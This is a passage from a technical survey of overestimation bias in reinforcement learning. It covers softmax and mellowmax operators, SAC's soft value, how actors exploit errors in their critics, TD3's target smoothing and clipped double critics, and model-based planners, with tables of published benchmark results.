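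Other estimators avoid splitting the data. D'Eramo and colleagues' weighted estimator (2016) averages all the estimates, weighting each by the estimated probability that it is the highest. This probability accounts for each estimate's uncertainty but is slow to calculate with many actions. Waltz and Okhrin's T-estimator instead uses a statistical test to compare every action with the one that has the highest estimate, drops those that are significantly worse, and averages the rest. A significance level of 50% leaves only the highest estimate, while lower levels keep more actions and so usually reduce the result.

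Applied to two options whose estimates have a known standard deviation of 1, the methods have these biases:

| Method | Options worth 1 and 0 | Both worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | +0.20 | +0.56 |
| Weighted by the probability of being highest | +0.04 | +0.40 |
| T-estimator at the 10% level | −0.09 | +0.25 |
| Split-sample mixture with a fixed weight of 0.44 | 0.00 | +0.35 |
| Split-sample double estimator | −0.31 | 0.00 |

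In Waltz and Okhrin's own comparison of two normally distributed options, the T-estimator had a smaller mean squared error than either the maximum estimator or the double estimator when the options were equal. When the options were far apart, all the biases vanished and the maximum estimator was best because it varied least.

On Sutton and Barto's small test, the T-estimator chose the wrong direction at close to the ideal rate when the significance level was 10% or lower. This test favours the method because all eight actions in the second state are equally good, so averaging their estimates does no harm. With a significance level of 40%, the T-estimator did worse than ordinary Q-learning after 500 episodes. Its overestimate was smaller than Q-learning's at first but took longer to fade.

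The test also assumes that the errors in different estimates are independent. If they are positively correlated, the test overstates the uncertainty in the difference between two options, keeps too many poor ones, and gives an average that is too low. Waltz and Okhrin correct for this in their simulations by including the covariance. For deep networks, they instead adjust the significance level during training. Their algorithm regularly follows the greedy policy for a few steps, adds the rewards it collects to an estimate of the remaining rewards, and compares the total with the network's prediction. It lowers the level if the predictions are too high and raises it if they are too low.

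## Softer maximum operators and entropy regularization

A hard maximum gives all the weight to one action, so its result includes that action's full error. A softer maximum spreads the weight over several actions, so some of their errors can cancel. Unlike a double estimator, it needs only one set of estimates, but the designer has to choose how soft to make it.

### Three ways to soften the maximum

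Let Q₁, …, Qₘ be the estimates for m actions and T a positive number called the temperature. Three formulas are common:

- Boltzmann average, often called softmax: Σ pᵢQᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σ exp(Qⱼ/T)
- log-sum-exp: T ln Σ exp(Qᵢ/T)
- mellowmax: T ln [(1/m) Σ exp(Qᵢ/T)]

Asadi and Littman (2016) proposed mellowmax in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. It equals log-sum-exp minus T ln m, where T is the temperature and m is the number of estimates. Mellowmax, log-sum-exp and the Boltzmann average all approach the maximum as the temperature falls to zero. As the temperature rises, mellowmax and the Boltzmann average approach the plain average of the estimates, while log-sum-exp grows without limit.

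Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the agent estimates them at 1 and −1:

| Temperature | Maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.98 |

Log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum at temperature 1 because it includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a choice is. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the agent's objective rewards entropy, two actions worth zero have a true soft value of 0.69, so the error is 1.13 − 0.69 ≈ 0.43, the same as mellowmax's error relative to zero.

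If the errors are instead independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average biases at temperature 1 are:

| Method | Actions worth 1 and 0 | Both worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +0.20 | +0.56 |
| Boltzmann average | 0.00 | +0.36 |
| Mellowmax | −0.20 | +0.21 |
| Log-sum-exp, relative to the true soft value | +0.18 | +0.21 |

The zero in the table depends on the temperature. For two actions whose true values differ by Δ, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the Boltzmann average is unbiased at T = σ²/Δ. At that temperature, the weight on each action equals the probability that it is the better one, for someone who knows the size of the gap but not its direction. The right temperature rises with the noise and falls as the gap grows, so no single temperature is right for every state.

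### Which versions still converge

Value iteration repeatedly replaces every estimate with its target. It converges to a single answer if the operator in the target is a non-expansion, which means that, like the plain maximum, it never amplifies a change in the estimates. Discounting then shrinks the change in each round, a property called contraction.

Log-sum-exp and mellowmax are non-expansions, meaning the result never changes by more than the largest change in any estimate. This is because raising estimate i slightly raises the result by pᵢ times as much, and the weights pᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The Boltzmann average lacks this property because a change in the estimates also changes the weights. If the estimates in the example move from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −1.1, the Boltzmann average rises by 0.119, more than either estimate moved, while mellowmax rises by 0.078.

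Asadi and Littman constructed a small problem in which the Boltzmann average has two fixed points, and Sarsa with a Boltzmann policy kept moving between them. They also ran value iteration on 200 random problems. With the Boltzmann average, it failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on eight problems and had several fixed points on three, but neither happened with mellowmax.

Values that fail to converge can still stay bounded. Song, Parr and Carin (2018) proved in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* that repeated Boltzmann updates end up no higher than the optimal values and at most a fixed distance below them. The lower bound can be very loose. With ten actions, a discount factor of 0.99, a temperature of 0.1 and a highest possible value of 100, it allows estimates 74 below the optimum.

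### The soft value in SAC

SAC maximizes reward plus T times the entropy of its policy. For one state, the best achievable total is

V = max over π of Σ π(a) [Q(a) − T ln π(a)].

The solution is the Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability pᵢ. Taking logarithms gives T ln pᵢ = Qᵢ − T ln Σ exp(Qⱼ/T), so

Qᵢ − T ln pᵢ = T ln Σ exp(Qⱼ/T)

for every action. In the example, the policy picks the actions with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. The action estimated at 1 gives 1 + 0.13, and the one estimated at −1 gives −1 + 2.13, so both give 1.13. The average estimate under this policy is the Boltzmann average, 0.76, and its entropy adds 0.37.

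A single sampled action can therefore replace the sum over all actions, which is impractical when actions are continuous. SAC trains an actor to approximate the Boltzmann policy, draws the next action a′ from it, and uses the target

y = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − T ln π(a′ | s′)].

As in Sarsa, the critic estimates the value of the agent's current policy. That policy is stochastic, so its value is an average over its actions, which repeated sampling estimates.

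The sampled target averages less than log-sum-exp if the actor differs from the Boltzmann policy. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives the shortfall as T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ. In the example, an actor that chose evenly would produce an average of 0.69, the correct soft value. The upward error arises as training shifts the actor towards the overestimated action.

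### Entropy does not remove the bias

Log-sum-exp is convex, so by Jensen's inequality zero-mean errors still raise it on average. Let μᵢ be the true values and εᵢ normal errors with variance σ². Then

E[T ln Σ exp((μᵢ + εᵢ)/T)] ≤ T ln Σ exp(μᵢ/T) + σ²/(2T).

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derives a discounted version of this upper bound for a critic's targets. The bound allows more bias at lower temperatures. *Mitigating Bias in Low-SNR Financial Reinforcement Learning via Quantum Representations* (2026) warns that the problem therefore gets worse when SAC's temperature falls during training. But the bound overstates the bias at low temperatures, because it goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero, while the actual bias approaches that of the hard maximum. For two equally good actions with σ = 1, the bias rises from 0.21 at temperature 1 to 0.56 as the temperature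 approaches zero.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trained two critics and used the lower estimate to reduce upward bias, rather than relying on entropy to control overestimation. SAC could learn even a difficult simulated humanoid task with one critic, but it learned significantly faster with two.

### G-learning: start soft and sharpen

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, proposed lowering the temperature as evidence accumulates. Their algorithm, G-learning, penalizes a policy for departing from a simple prior policy ρ. For rewards instead of the costs used in the paper, its value for the next state is

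T ln Σ ρ(a) exp(G(s′, a)/T),

where G plays the role of Q. If ρ treats all actions equally, this is mellowmax. At a very high temperature the target averages over ρ and is usually too low, while at zero temperature it is the maximum and is too high. The target changes continuously in between, so some temperature must give no new bias. The argument doesn't reveal which one.

In practice, Fox and colleagues set 1/T = kt, where t counts updates and k is a constant. The two-action formula T = σ²/Δ partly supports this choice. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the value of 1/T that makes the estimate unbiased rises linearly with the amount of data.

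They tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, where the agent sometimes slid into a neighbouring square. In one version, every step had a fixed cost of 1. In another, each cost was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. In a third, every move had its own mean cost, between 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 4. Each algorithm made 250,000 updates in each of 100 runs, on states and actions chosen at random so that exploration could not affect the comparison.

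With noisy costs, G-learning beat Q-learning, Double Q-learning and three other methods on value bias, absolute error and the quality of the learned policy. Averaging over random actions also beat Q-learning at first, but settled on the wrong values. However, Fox and colleagues chose the setting k separately for each version after five preliminary runs, and their choices differed by a factor of 20. Q-learning had no comparable setting to tune.

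### The Boltzmann average in deep Q-learning

Song and colleagues replaced the maximum in DQN's target with the Boltzmann average and left exploration unchanged. Any difference in scores therefore came from the target. They used six Atari games and five random seeds, and tried temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. These are the average scores at the best temperature for each game:

| Game | Maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
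|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

The soft targets also produced lower value estimates and smaller, steadier gradients. Reporting the best of three temperatures favours the soft targets somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain the difference on Asterix, where ordinary DQN's estimates and gradients grew very large. Mellowmax did as well as the Boltzmann average overall, so the Boltzmann average's theoretical risk of several fixed points did no obvious harm in these experiments.

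The temperature mattered greatly when Song and colleagues added the Boltzmann average to Double DQN:

| Game | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 | Ordinary Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 12,069 | 11,049 | 11,191 | 10,578 |
| Asterix | 3,477 | 10,266 | 6,588 | 5,524 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 2,701 | 6,254 | 5,695 |

A temperature of 1 gave the best score on Q*bert but a very poor one on Seaquest. Song and colleagues attribute the poor result on Asterix at this temperature to underestimation.

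### From the maximum to the policy's own average

Omura and colleagues' Annealed Q-learning moves in the opposite direction from G-learning. Its targets start close to the maximum and end at the average over the actor's actions. In an actor-critic method, an ordinary critic can only reflect an improvement after the actor has made it. Bootstrapping from better actions early on speeds this up but adds overestimation, which the later targets remove.

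Computing a true maximum over continuous actions is impractical, so the method changes the critic's loss instead. It multiplies the squared error by a level between 0.5 and 1 when the target is above the estimate, and by one minus that level when the target is below it. If targets of 1 and −1 are equally common, the estimate that minimizes the loss is their mean, 0, at a level of 0.5, and 0.8 at a level of 0.9. The level decreases linearly throughout training, reaching 0.5 at the end.

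Omura and colleagues tested annealing on ten simulated movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, using ten seeds and three million steps. It raised SAC's average score from 658 to 746 and TD3's from 493 to 740. Annealed SAC also outperformed standard SAC on most of the ten robot-arm tasks they tried.

Keeping the level fixed separates the benefit of annealing from the benefit of higher targets:

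| Starting or fixed level | Annealed to 0.5 | Fixed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 720 | 731 |
| 0.8 | 742 | 683 |
| 0.9 | 746 | 588 |
| 0.95 | 736 | 365 |

The best annealed score is only slightly above the best fixed one, and their confidence intervals overlap. Annealing mainly makes a badly chosen level less harmful. The bias, measured against Monte Carlo returns, grew with the level, and the annealed version's bias ended close to SAC's. A fixed level of 0.7 scored well above SAC despite its larger bias. One possible reason is that SAC already lowers its targets by using two critics, so raising them moderately may do more good than harm.

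### What a softer maximum costs

A softer maximum can change which policy is best, even with perfect estimates. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with actions between −1 and 1. In the first state, negative actions lead to a good state and the others lead to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the action range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of −1.

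An agent that can pick actions precisely should go to the good state. But at temperature 1, ignoring discounting, the soft values are

good: ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.6, and bad: ln(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.3.

The bad state looks better because the agent can act completely at random there without losing anything more. SAC learned to go to the bad state and PPO to the good one. The same paper proves that adding suitable states to any problem can make the entropy-seeking policy arbitrarily bad without changing the true optimum. In a quadrotor flight-control task, SAC did well with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one, where PPO succeeded.

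In the small example, lowering the temperature to 0.8 would make the good state look better. Multiplying every reward by 1.25 would have the same effect on the policy, because the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so a temperature that suits one task can fail on another. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 chooses the better one 52% of the time. With rewards a hundred times larger, it chooses the better one more than 99.99% of the time.

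Haarnoja and colleagues found that, on a simulated four-legged robot, a policy trained with small rewards stayed almost uniformly random and learned little. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck with poor behaviour.

In a follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) adjusted the temperature automatically to keep the policy's average entropy near a chosen target. This largely removed the need to tune the temperature for each task. However, the adjustment is based on the policy's entropy rather than the noise in the critic, and it sets one temperature for all states.

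*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) sets the entropy terms in the actor's training and the critic's targets separately. Without the entropy bonus in its targets, the critic estimates ordinary returns even if the actor remains random, but the targets still contain the errors in the estimated values of the actions the actor prefers.

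## How a policy exploits errors in its critic

Because an actor learns from the critic's estimates alone, it moves towards an overrated action as readily as towards a good one.

### Climbing a false peak

Suppose there is a single state, and the action a can be any number between −1 and 1. The true value is −a², so the best action is 0. The critic is correct except for a narrow false peak around 0.8:

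Q(a) = −a² + exp(−(a − 0.8)²/(2 × 0.1²)).

At 0.8, the critic predicts −0.64 + 1 = 0.36, but the action's true value is −0.64. The peak is slightly to the left, at 0.78, where the prediction is 0.37 and the true value is −0.61.

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the action a small step in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. At a = 0.6, the true value falls as a increases, but the critic's estimate rises, so the actor moves right. The actor ends up on the false peak if it starts above about 0.55, and at 0, where the critic is correct, if it starts below that. A maximum over all actions would always pick the false peak, but an actor finds only the errors it can reach by gradient ascent.

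This critic's average error is only 0.12 over actions spaced evenly across the range, but its error is 0.99 at the action on the false peak where the actor settles. A false dip of the same size would not offset this error, because the actor would move away from the dip.

### The proof in the TD3 paper

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that an actor's update leads to overestimation under certain conditions. They compare two updates of the same small length, both starting from the current policy π. The real update follows the critic's gradient and gives a policy π_approx. The imaginary one follows the gradient of the true values Q^π and gives π_true. With all values averaged over the states that π visits, the argument is:

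1. The real update goes in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest. If the step is small enough, the critic therefore rates π_approx at least as highly as π_true.
2. Assume that the critic's estimate for π_true is not too low.
3. The imaginary update goes in the direction that raises the true value fastest. If the step is small enough, the true value of π_true is therefore at least that of π_approx.

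Together, these give

Q(π_approx) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q^π(π_true) ≥ Q^π(π_approx),

so the critic's estimate for the updated policy is at least its true value.

Suppose an action has two components, x and y, and the actor currently outputs (0, 0). The true value is x, but the critic estimates x + y. If the actor could follow the gradient of the true value, a step of length 0.1 would take it to (0.1, 0), where the estimate and the true value are both 0.1. It follows the critic's gradient instead, so the same step takes it to about (0.071, 0.071), where the critic estimates 0.141 and the true value is 0.071.

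The second step of the proof is a substantial assumption. If the critic's estimates are all 5 too low, the actor still favours actions that are overrated relative to others, but the estimates stay below the true values. The proof also doesn't show how large the overestimation is, or how small an update step has to be. If the two updates can differ in length, the proof requires the critic to be correct on average for every policy along a stretch between π and π_true.

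The proof also doesn't guarantee that the critic overestimates the updated policy's own return. Q^π is the value of taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy. The updated policy uses its new actions at every later step too, so it may get a higher return.

### DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG for a million steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one. On both, the critic's average estimate was clearly above the current policy's average return.

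Both double estimators have been adapted to actor-critic learning. The version based on Double DQN scored the current actor's action with the delayed critic. It overestimated about as much as DDPG because the actor changes slowly, which left the current and delayed critics too similar to provide independent estimates. Training two separate actor-critic pairs, each scored by the other's critic, reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it.

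Another experiment on Hopper separated the effects of the actor and bootstrapping. When the policy stayed fixed, the critic's values converged whether the target network updated slowly or copied the critic at every step. But fast-updating target networks made the values diverge when the actor was learning from the critic, so bootstrapping alone was not enough to cause the divergence in this test.

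### Target policy smoothing

TD3 reduces the effect of narrow false peaks by adding noise to the next action in the critic's target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′) + ε).

The noise ε is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5. Q and π are delayed copies of the critic and policy, and the full algorithm uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Over many updates, the target averages the estimates for a range of nearby actions.

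In the one-dimensional example, averaging over this noise multiplies the height of the false peak by 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.45. It also lowers the true part of the value by 0.04, the variance of the noise. The averages are then:

| Action | Critic | Critic, averaged over noise | True value, averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.23 | −0.68 |

The correct action now has the higher value. If the actor chooses 0.8 in the next state, the error entering the target is 0.45 instead of 1. A false peak of width 1 would keep 98% of its height, so smoothing barely reduces broad errors.

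Smoothing doesn't guarantee that the actor leaves the false peak. The averaged curve still has a lower peak near 0.6, and an actor that climbed this curve from any point above 0.44 would end up there. In TD3, the actor follows the gradient of the unsmoothed critic rather than the averaged curve, and it benefits from smoothing only because the critic has learned from smoother targets.

### Delayed policy updates

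TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink before the next actor update. A longer delay would shrink them further, but Fujimoto and colleagues trained the critics only once per environment step, so a long delay would have left the actor with too little training.

They tested smoothing and delayed updates by removing each from TD3 and by adding each to their own retuned version of DDPG. These are the average returns over ten runs:

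| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with delayed updates | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

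Removing either delayed policy updates or target policy smoothing from TD3 reduced its return on Hopper by about 27%, but removing the delay made almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Adding only one of them to DDPG did not bring its return close to TD3's on Hopper, Walker2d or Ant, so most of the improvement on these tasks required the second critic or a combination of changes.

### When new data correct the critic

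An actor that moves to a false peak also collects the data needed to remove it. In the example, the agent tries an action near 0.78, for which the critic predicts 0.37, and gets −0.61. As the critic learns from such results, the peak shrinks and the actor moves to either the true optimum or another action that the critic overestimates.

This correction takes time. If the replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, a random batch of 256 includes a particular new one only about once in 390 critic updates. Meanwhile, with 16 critic updates per environment step and one actor update for every two of those, the actor changes eight times for each new transition.

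*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing et al., 2024) describes the actor's training as an adversarial search for overestimated values. The paper points out that a replay buffer can cover the states well but still lack the transitions needed to correct the critic. Suppose an old policy turned left in some state, but the current policy would turn right. The target for the preceding action uses the estimated value of turning right, although the agent may never have tried it in that state.

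To test this, they trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, and set aside 5% of the transitions for validation. They later reset the simulator to the states in these transitions and tried the current policy's actions. The critic's error was smallest on the training data, larger on the stored validation actions, and largest on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew as they raised the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 8 and then 16, even though the agent used two critics and a network design meant to prevent divergence. The values did not diverge permanently, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

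Their remedy was to replace 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model, which predicted the result of the current policy's action in a stored state. These predictions can also be wrong, but the actor isn't trained to exploit the model's errors directly. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset collects no new data, so errors in the estimated values of untried actions can persist indefinitely.

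Changing the critic's network can also reduce the errors the actor can exploit. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz et al., 2024) tested more than 60 variants of SAC on 14 tasks. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer of a network, reduced overestimation more than techniques designed to reduce it. It was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did very poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks, so less overestimation did not always mean better performance.

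### Limiting how far the policy moves

Another approach is to keep each new policy close to the one that collected the latest data. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Chao and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper bound on the critic's error after a policy change. The bound adds the error of the previous fit to terms for how much the targets and the data have changed. Keeping consecutive policies similar limits those changes, so the algorithm penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them.

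For two normally distributed policies with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.2 and the divergence is limited to 0.1 per round, the mean action can move by at most 0.09 each round. In the false-peak example, an actor with a mean action of 0.6 would need at least three rounds to move its mean to the top. In the first round, about 24% of its actions would fall between 0.7 and 0.9, so the critic would receive evidence against the peak before the actor's mean reached it.

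*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a limit in REPPO, an algorithm that trains its critic only on data from the latest policy. At each state, REPPO estimates how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Within the limit, the update changes the policy to increase the critic's estimate and the policy's entropy, but beyond it, the update only moves the policy back toward the earlier one. REPPO uses neither a second critic nor a target network, and it performed well on more than 30 tasks with the same settings. Its critic also learns from several actual rewards before bootstrapping, so the limit alone does not explain its stability.

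PPO, another algorithm that learns from recent data, instead limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of each sampled action. *FERPO* (2026) warns that a limit on the average KL divergence doesn't guarantee a limit in every state. If a policy stays the same in 99 states but its mean action moves by two standard deviations in the hundredth, the divergence in that state is 2, but the average over all the states is 0.02. If the critic has a false peak in that state, the policy can move onto it while the average stays within its limit.

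### Planners that search a learned value function

Some agents choose actions by planning instead of using the actor directly. TD-MPC2, a common example, has a learned model that predicts the results of different action sequences. It looks three steps ahead and scores each sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃)),

where the rewards and the final state s₃ are predictions. The planner repeatedly samples 512 sequences and concentrates on the best ones, then carries out the first action and plans again. If the critic overrates a final state, the planner favours sequences that lead there.

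Looking further ahead would reduce the weight on the critic, but it makes good sequences harder to find. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten possible actions per step and only one correct sequence. A thousand random samples have a 63% chance of including a correct sequence of three steps, but only about a one in ten million chance of including one of ten steps.

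Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how much TD-MPC2's critic overestimated the return of the learned policy from the starting states:

| Task | Dimensions of each action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, Slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, Run | 61 | 2,159% |

They attribute these errors to a mismatch between the planner and the actor. The planner collects the data, but the critic's targets use the actor's actions, which the agent may never try. In their example, the critic overestimates the value of one of two end states. From one starting point, the planner always finds a better route to the other end state, so the agent never visits the overestimated one and the error remains. From another starting point, the error leads the planner to the worse end state. A greedy policy would have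 visited the overestimated state immediately and corrected its value.

Planning also gives some protection against critic errors. According to the bounds Lin and colleagues use, looking three steps ahead with γ = 0.99 reduces the worst-case loss from a given error to about a third of a greedy policy's. This helps explain why TD-MPC2 can perform well on some tasks despite overestimating values.

Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², rewards the actor for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose. This greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks. On two tasks, an actor that only imitated the planner and ignored the critic did almost as well. Avoiding untried actions therefore seems to have mattered more on those two tasks than improving the actor with the critic.

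Chang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the planner's own returns and found that the critic could overestimate these too. They then added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts without planning. Overestimation rose in nearly every environment they measured, and returns fell in all but one. MR.Q's learned model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, so poor predictions of the next state could not easily explain why planning helped TD-MPC2 but harmed MR.Q.

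They then created MRS.Q, which plans but uses the lowest estimate from ten critics, both to compute targets and to score sequences. The comparison below also includes BMPC and BOOM, two other methods that train the actor to imitate the planner. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

| Algorithm | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
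|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q also changed a few other settings, but reducing its critics from ten to two lowered its Gym score by 0.63 and its score on the humanoid with hands by 0.40. On DeepMind Control, the score fell by only 0.04, and MR.Q without a planner still scored slightly higher than MRS.Q. Correcting the overestimation thus made planning useful on some tasks but not better everywhere.

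Chang and colleagues object to imitating the planner because its choices change much more during training than the actor's do. *DPMPC* (2026) splits the critic's error into a fitting error and a part caused by the mismatch between actor and planner. The second part disappears if the two behave identically, but the planner's choices can form several separate clusters, which an actor with a single normal distribution cannot reproduce. *DPMPC* therefore uses a more flexible actor.

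Some methods also replan from old states to give the actor better examples to imitate. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that the agent never carries out these new plans. If a plan exploits an error in the model or the critic, new data may never correct the error.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) lowers a plan's final value when several critics disagree about it. It combines this penalty with two other changes to TD-M(PC)². With all three changes, the average return rose from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task but fell from 852 to 658 on a running task. The new returns varied widely between runs on both tasks, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

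A more powerful search does not always exploit the critic more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with planners that sample sequences. Looking ten steps ahead, they all overestimated returns by 2.05 to 2.19. Much of this shared error arose because the learned value was deliberately optimistic. At 20 and 30 steps, one gradient-based planner was the most optimistic, but the differences were still small.

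A critic can also overestimate its own policy's returns and underestimate those of a better policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's critic on the actions of a much stronger BMPC policy in a simulated dog-running task. When trained without a planner, the critic greatly underestimated the returns and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Training with a planner made the underestimation much smaller. The planner samples many random actions as well as the actor's suggestions, so it can find good actions that the critic underrates.

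## Clipped double critics, which take the lower of two estimates

Clipped double Q-learning trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced it as part of TD3, after finding that neither existing double estimator removed the overestimation in actor-critic learning.

The version based on Double DQN did little to reduce overestimation because the actor hardly changes before the delayed critic catches up. With TD3's settings, each update moves the delayed critic 0.5% of the way towards the current one, so it lags by about 200 updates on average.

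The two actor-critic pairs in the version based on Double Q-learning are not independent either, because each critic's targets use the other's estimates and both critics learn from the same replay buffer. Suppose an action is worth 10, the critic that trained the actor estimates 12, and the other critic estimates 13. Double Q-learning would use 13, a larger overestimate than the 12 from the first critic alone. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore cap the other critic's estimate at the first critic's, which means taking the lower of the two. Here the target would use 12, and if the other critic had estimated 9, it would use 9.

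### TD3 step by step

TD3 uses only one actor, to save computation, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the actor's action plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and store the transition.
2. Draw 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each, let the delayed actor choose an action in the next state, and add the clipped smoothing noise to get a′.
4. Compute one target for both critics from their delayed copies: y = r + γ min[Q₁⁻(s′, a′), Q₂⁻(s′, a′)]. If the episode ended at s′ for any reason except the time limit, the target is just r.
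5. Move both critics towards y.
6. On every second step, adjust the actor to raise Q₁, and move the three delayed copies towards the current networks.

Nagarajan and colleagues list four ways clipped double critics differ from Double Q-learning. The critics share one target, the target uses the lower of two estimates, a single policy chooses the action, and both critics train on the same batches.

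Sharing everything has an odd consequence when the values are in tables. Both tables move towards the same number, so each update multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α. Fujimoto and colleagues use this to prove that the method converges to the optimal values under much the same conditions as Double Q-learning. But if the two tables start out equal, they stay equal, and the method is then ordinary Q-learning. On the roulette table it would overestimate just as badly. (Updating one randomly chosen table at a time avoids this, and the proof covers that version too.)

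Neural critics start from different random weights, so they generalize differently from the same data. Clipping reduces overestimation only where their estimates differ, so it cannot remove an error that both critics share.

### The SAC version

SAC makes the same change to its own target, replacing a single critic's estimate with the lower of two:

y = r + γ {min[Q₁⁻(s′, a′), Q₂⁻(s′, a′)] − T ln π(a′ | s′)}.

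In the first version of SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a third network to predict the part in braces, and the critics bootstrapped from a delayed copy of it. They later found this network unnecessary and dropped it.

| | Next action | Value in the target | What the actor tries to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Delayed actor's action plus clipped noise | Lower estimate | First critic's estimate |
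| SAC | Sample from the current actor | Lower estimate plus entropy bonus | Lower estimate plus entropy bonus |

Neither actor follows the mean of the two critics.

The difference between the actors matters when only one critic is wrong. In the earlier example, the true value is −a² and the first critic has a false peak near 0.8. If the second critic is correct, TD3's actor can still climb the peak and choose 0.78, which is worth −0.61. The target then uses the second critic's correct estimate of −0.61, so the error doesn't spread to earlier states. An actor that maximizes the minimum of the two estimates is unaffected by the peak and chooses 0, the best action.

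Now suppose the first critic is correct and the second has a false dip at 0, with a depth of 1 and a width of 0.1. TD3's actor chooses 0, and without smoothing noise the target is too low by 1. An actor that maximizes the minimum of the two critics settles at the edge of the dip, at 0.28 or −0.28. It loses 0.08 in true value, and the estimate there is only 0.02 too low. However, TD3 keeps collecting data at 0, which will correct the second critic, while the other actor returns to 0 only through random exploration.

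### How far the minimum lowers the target

For any two numbers A and B,

min(A, B) = (A + B)/2 − |A − B|/2.

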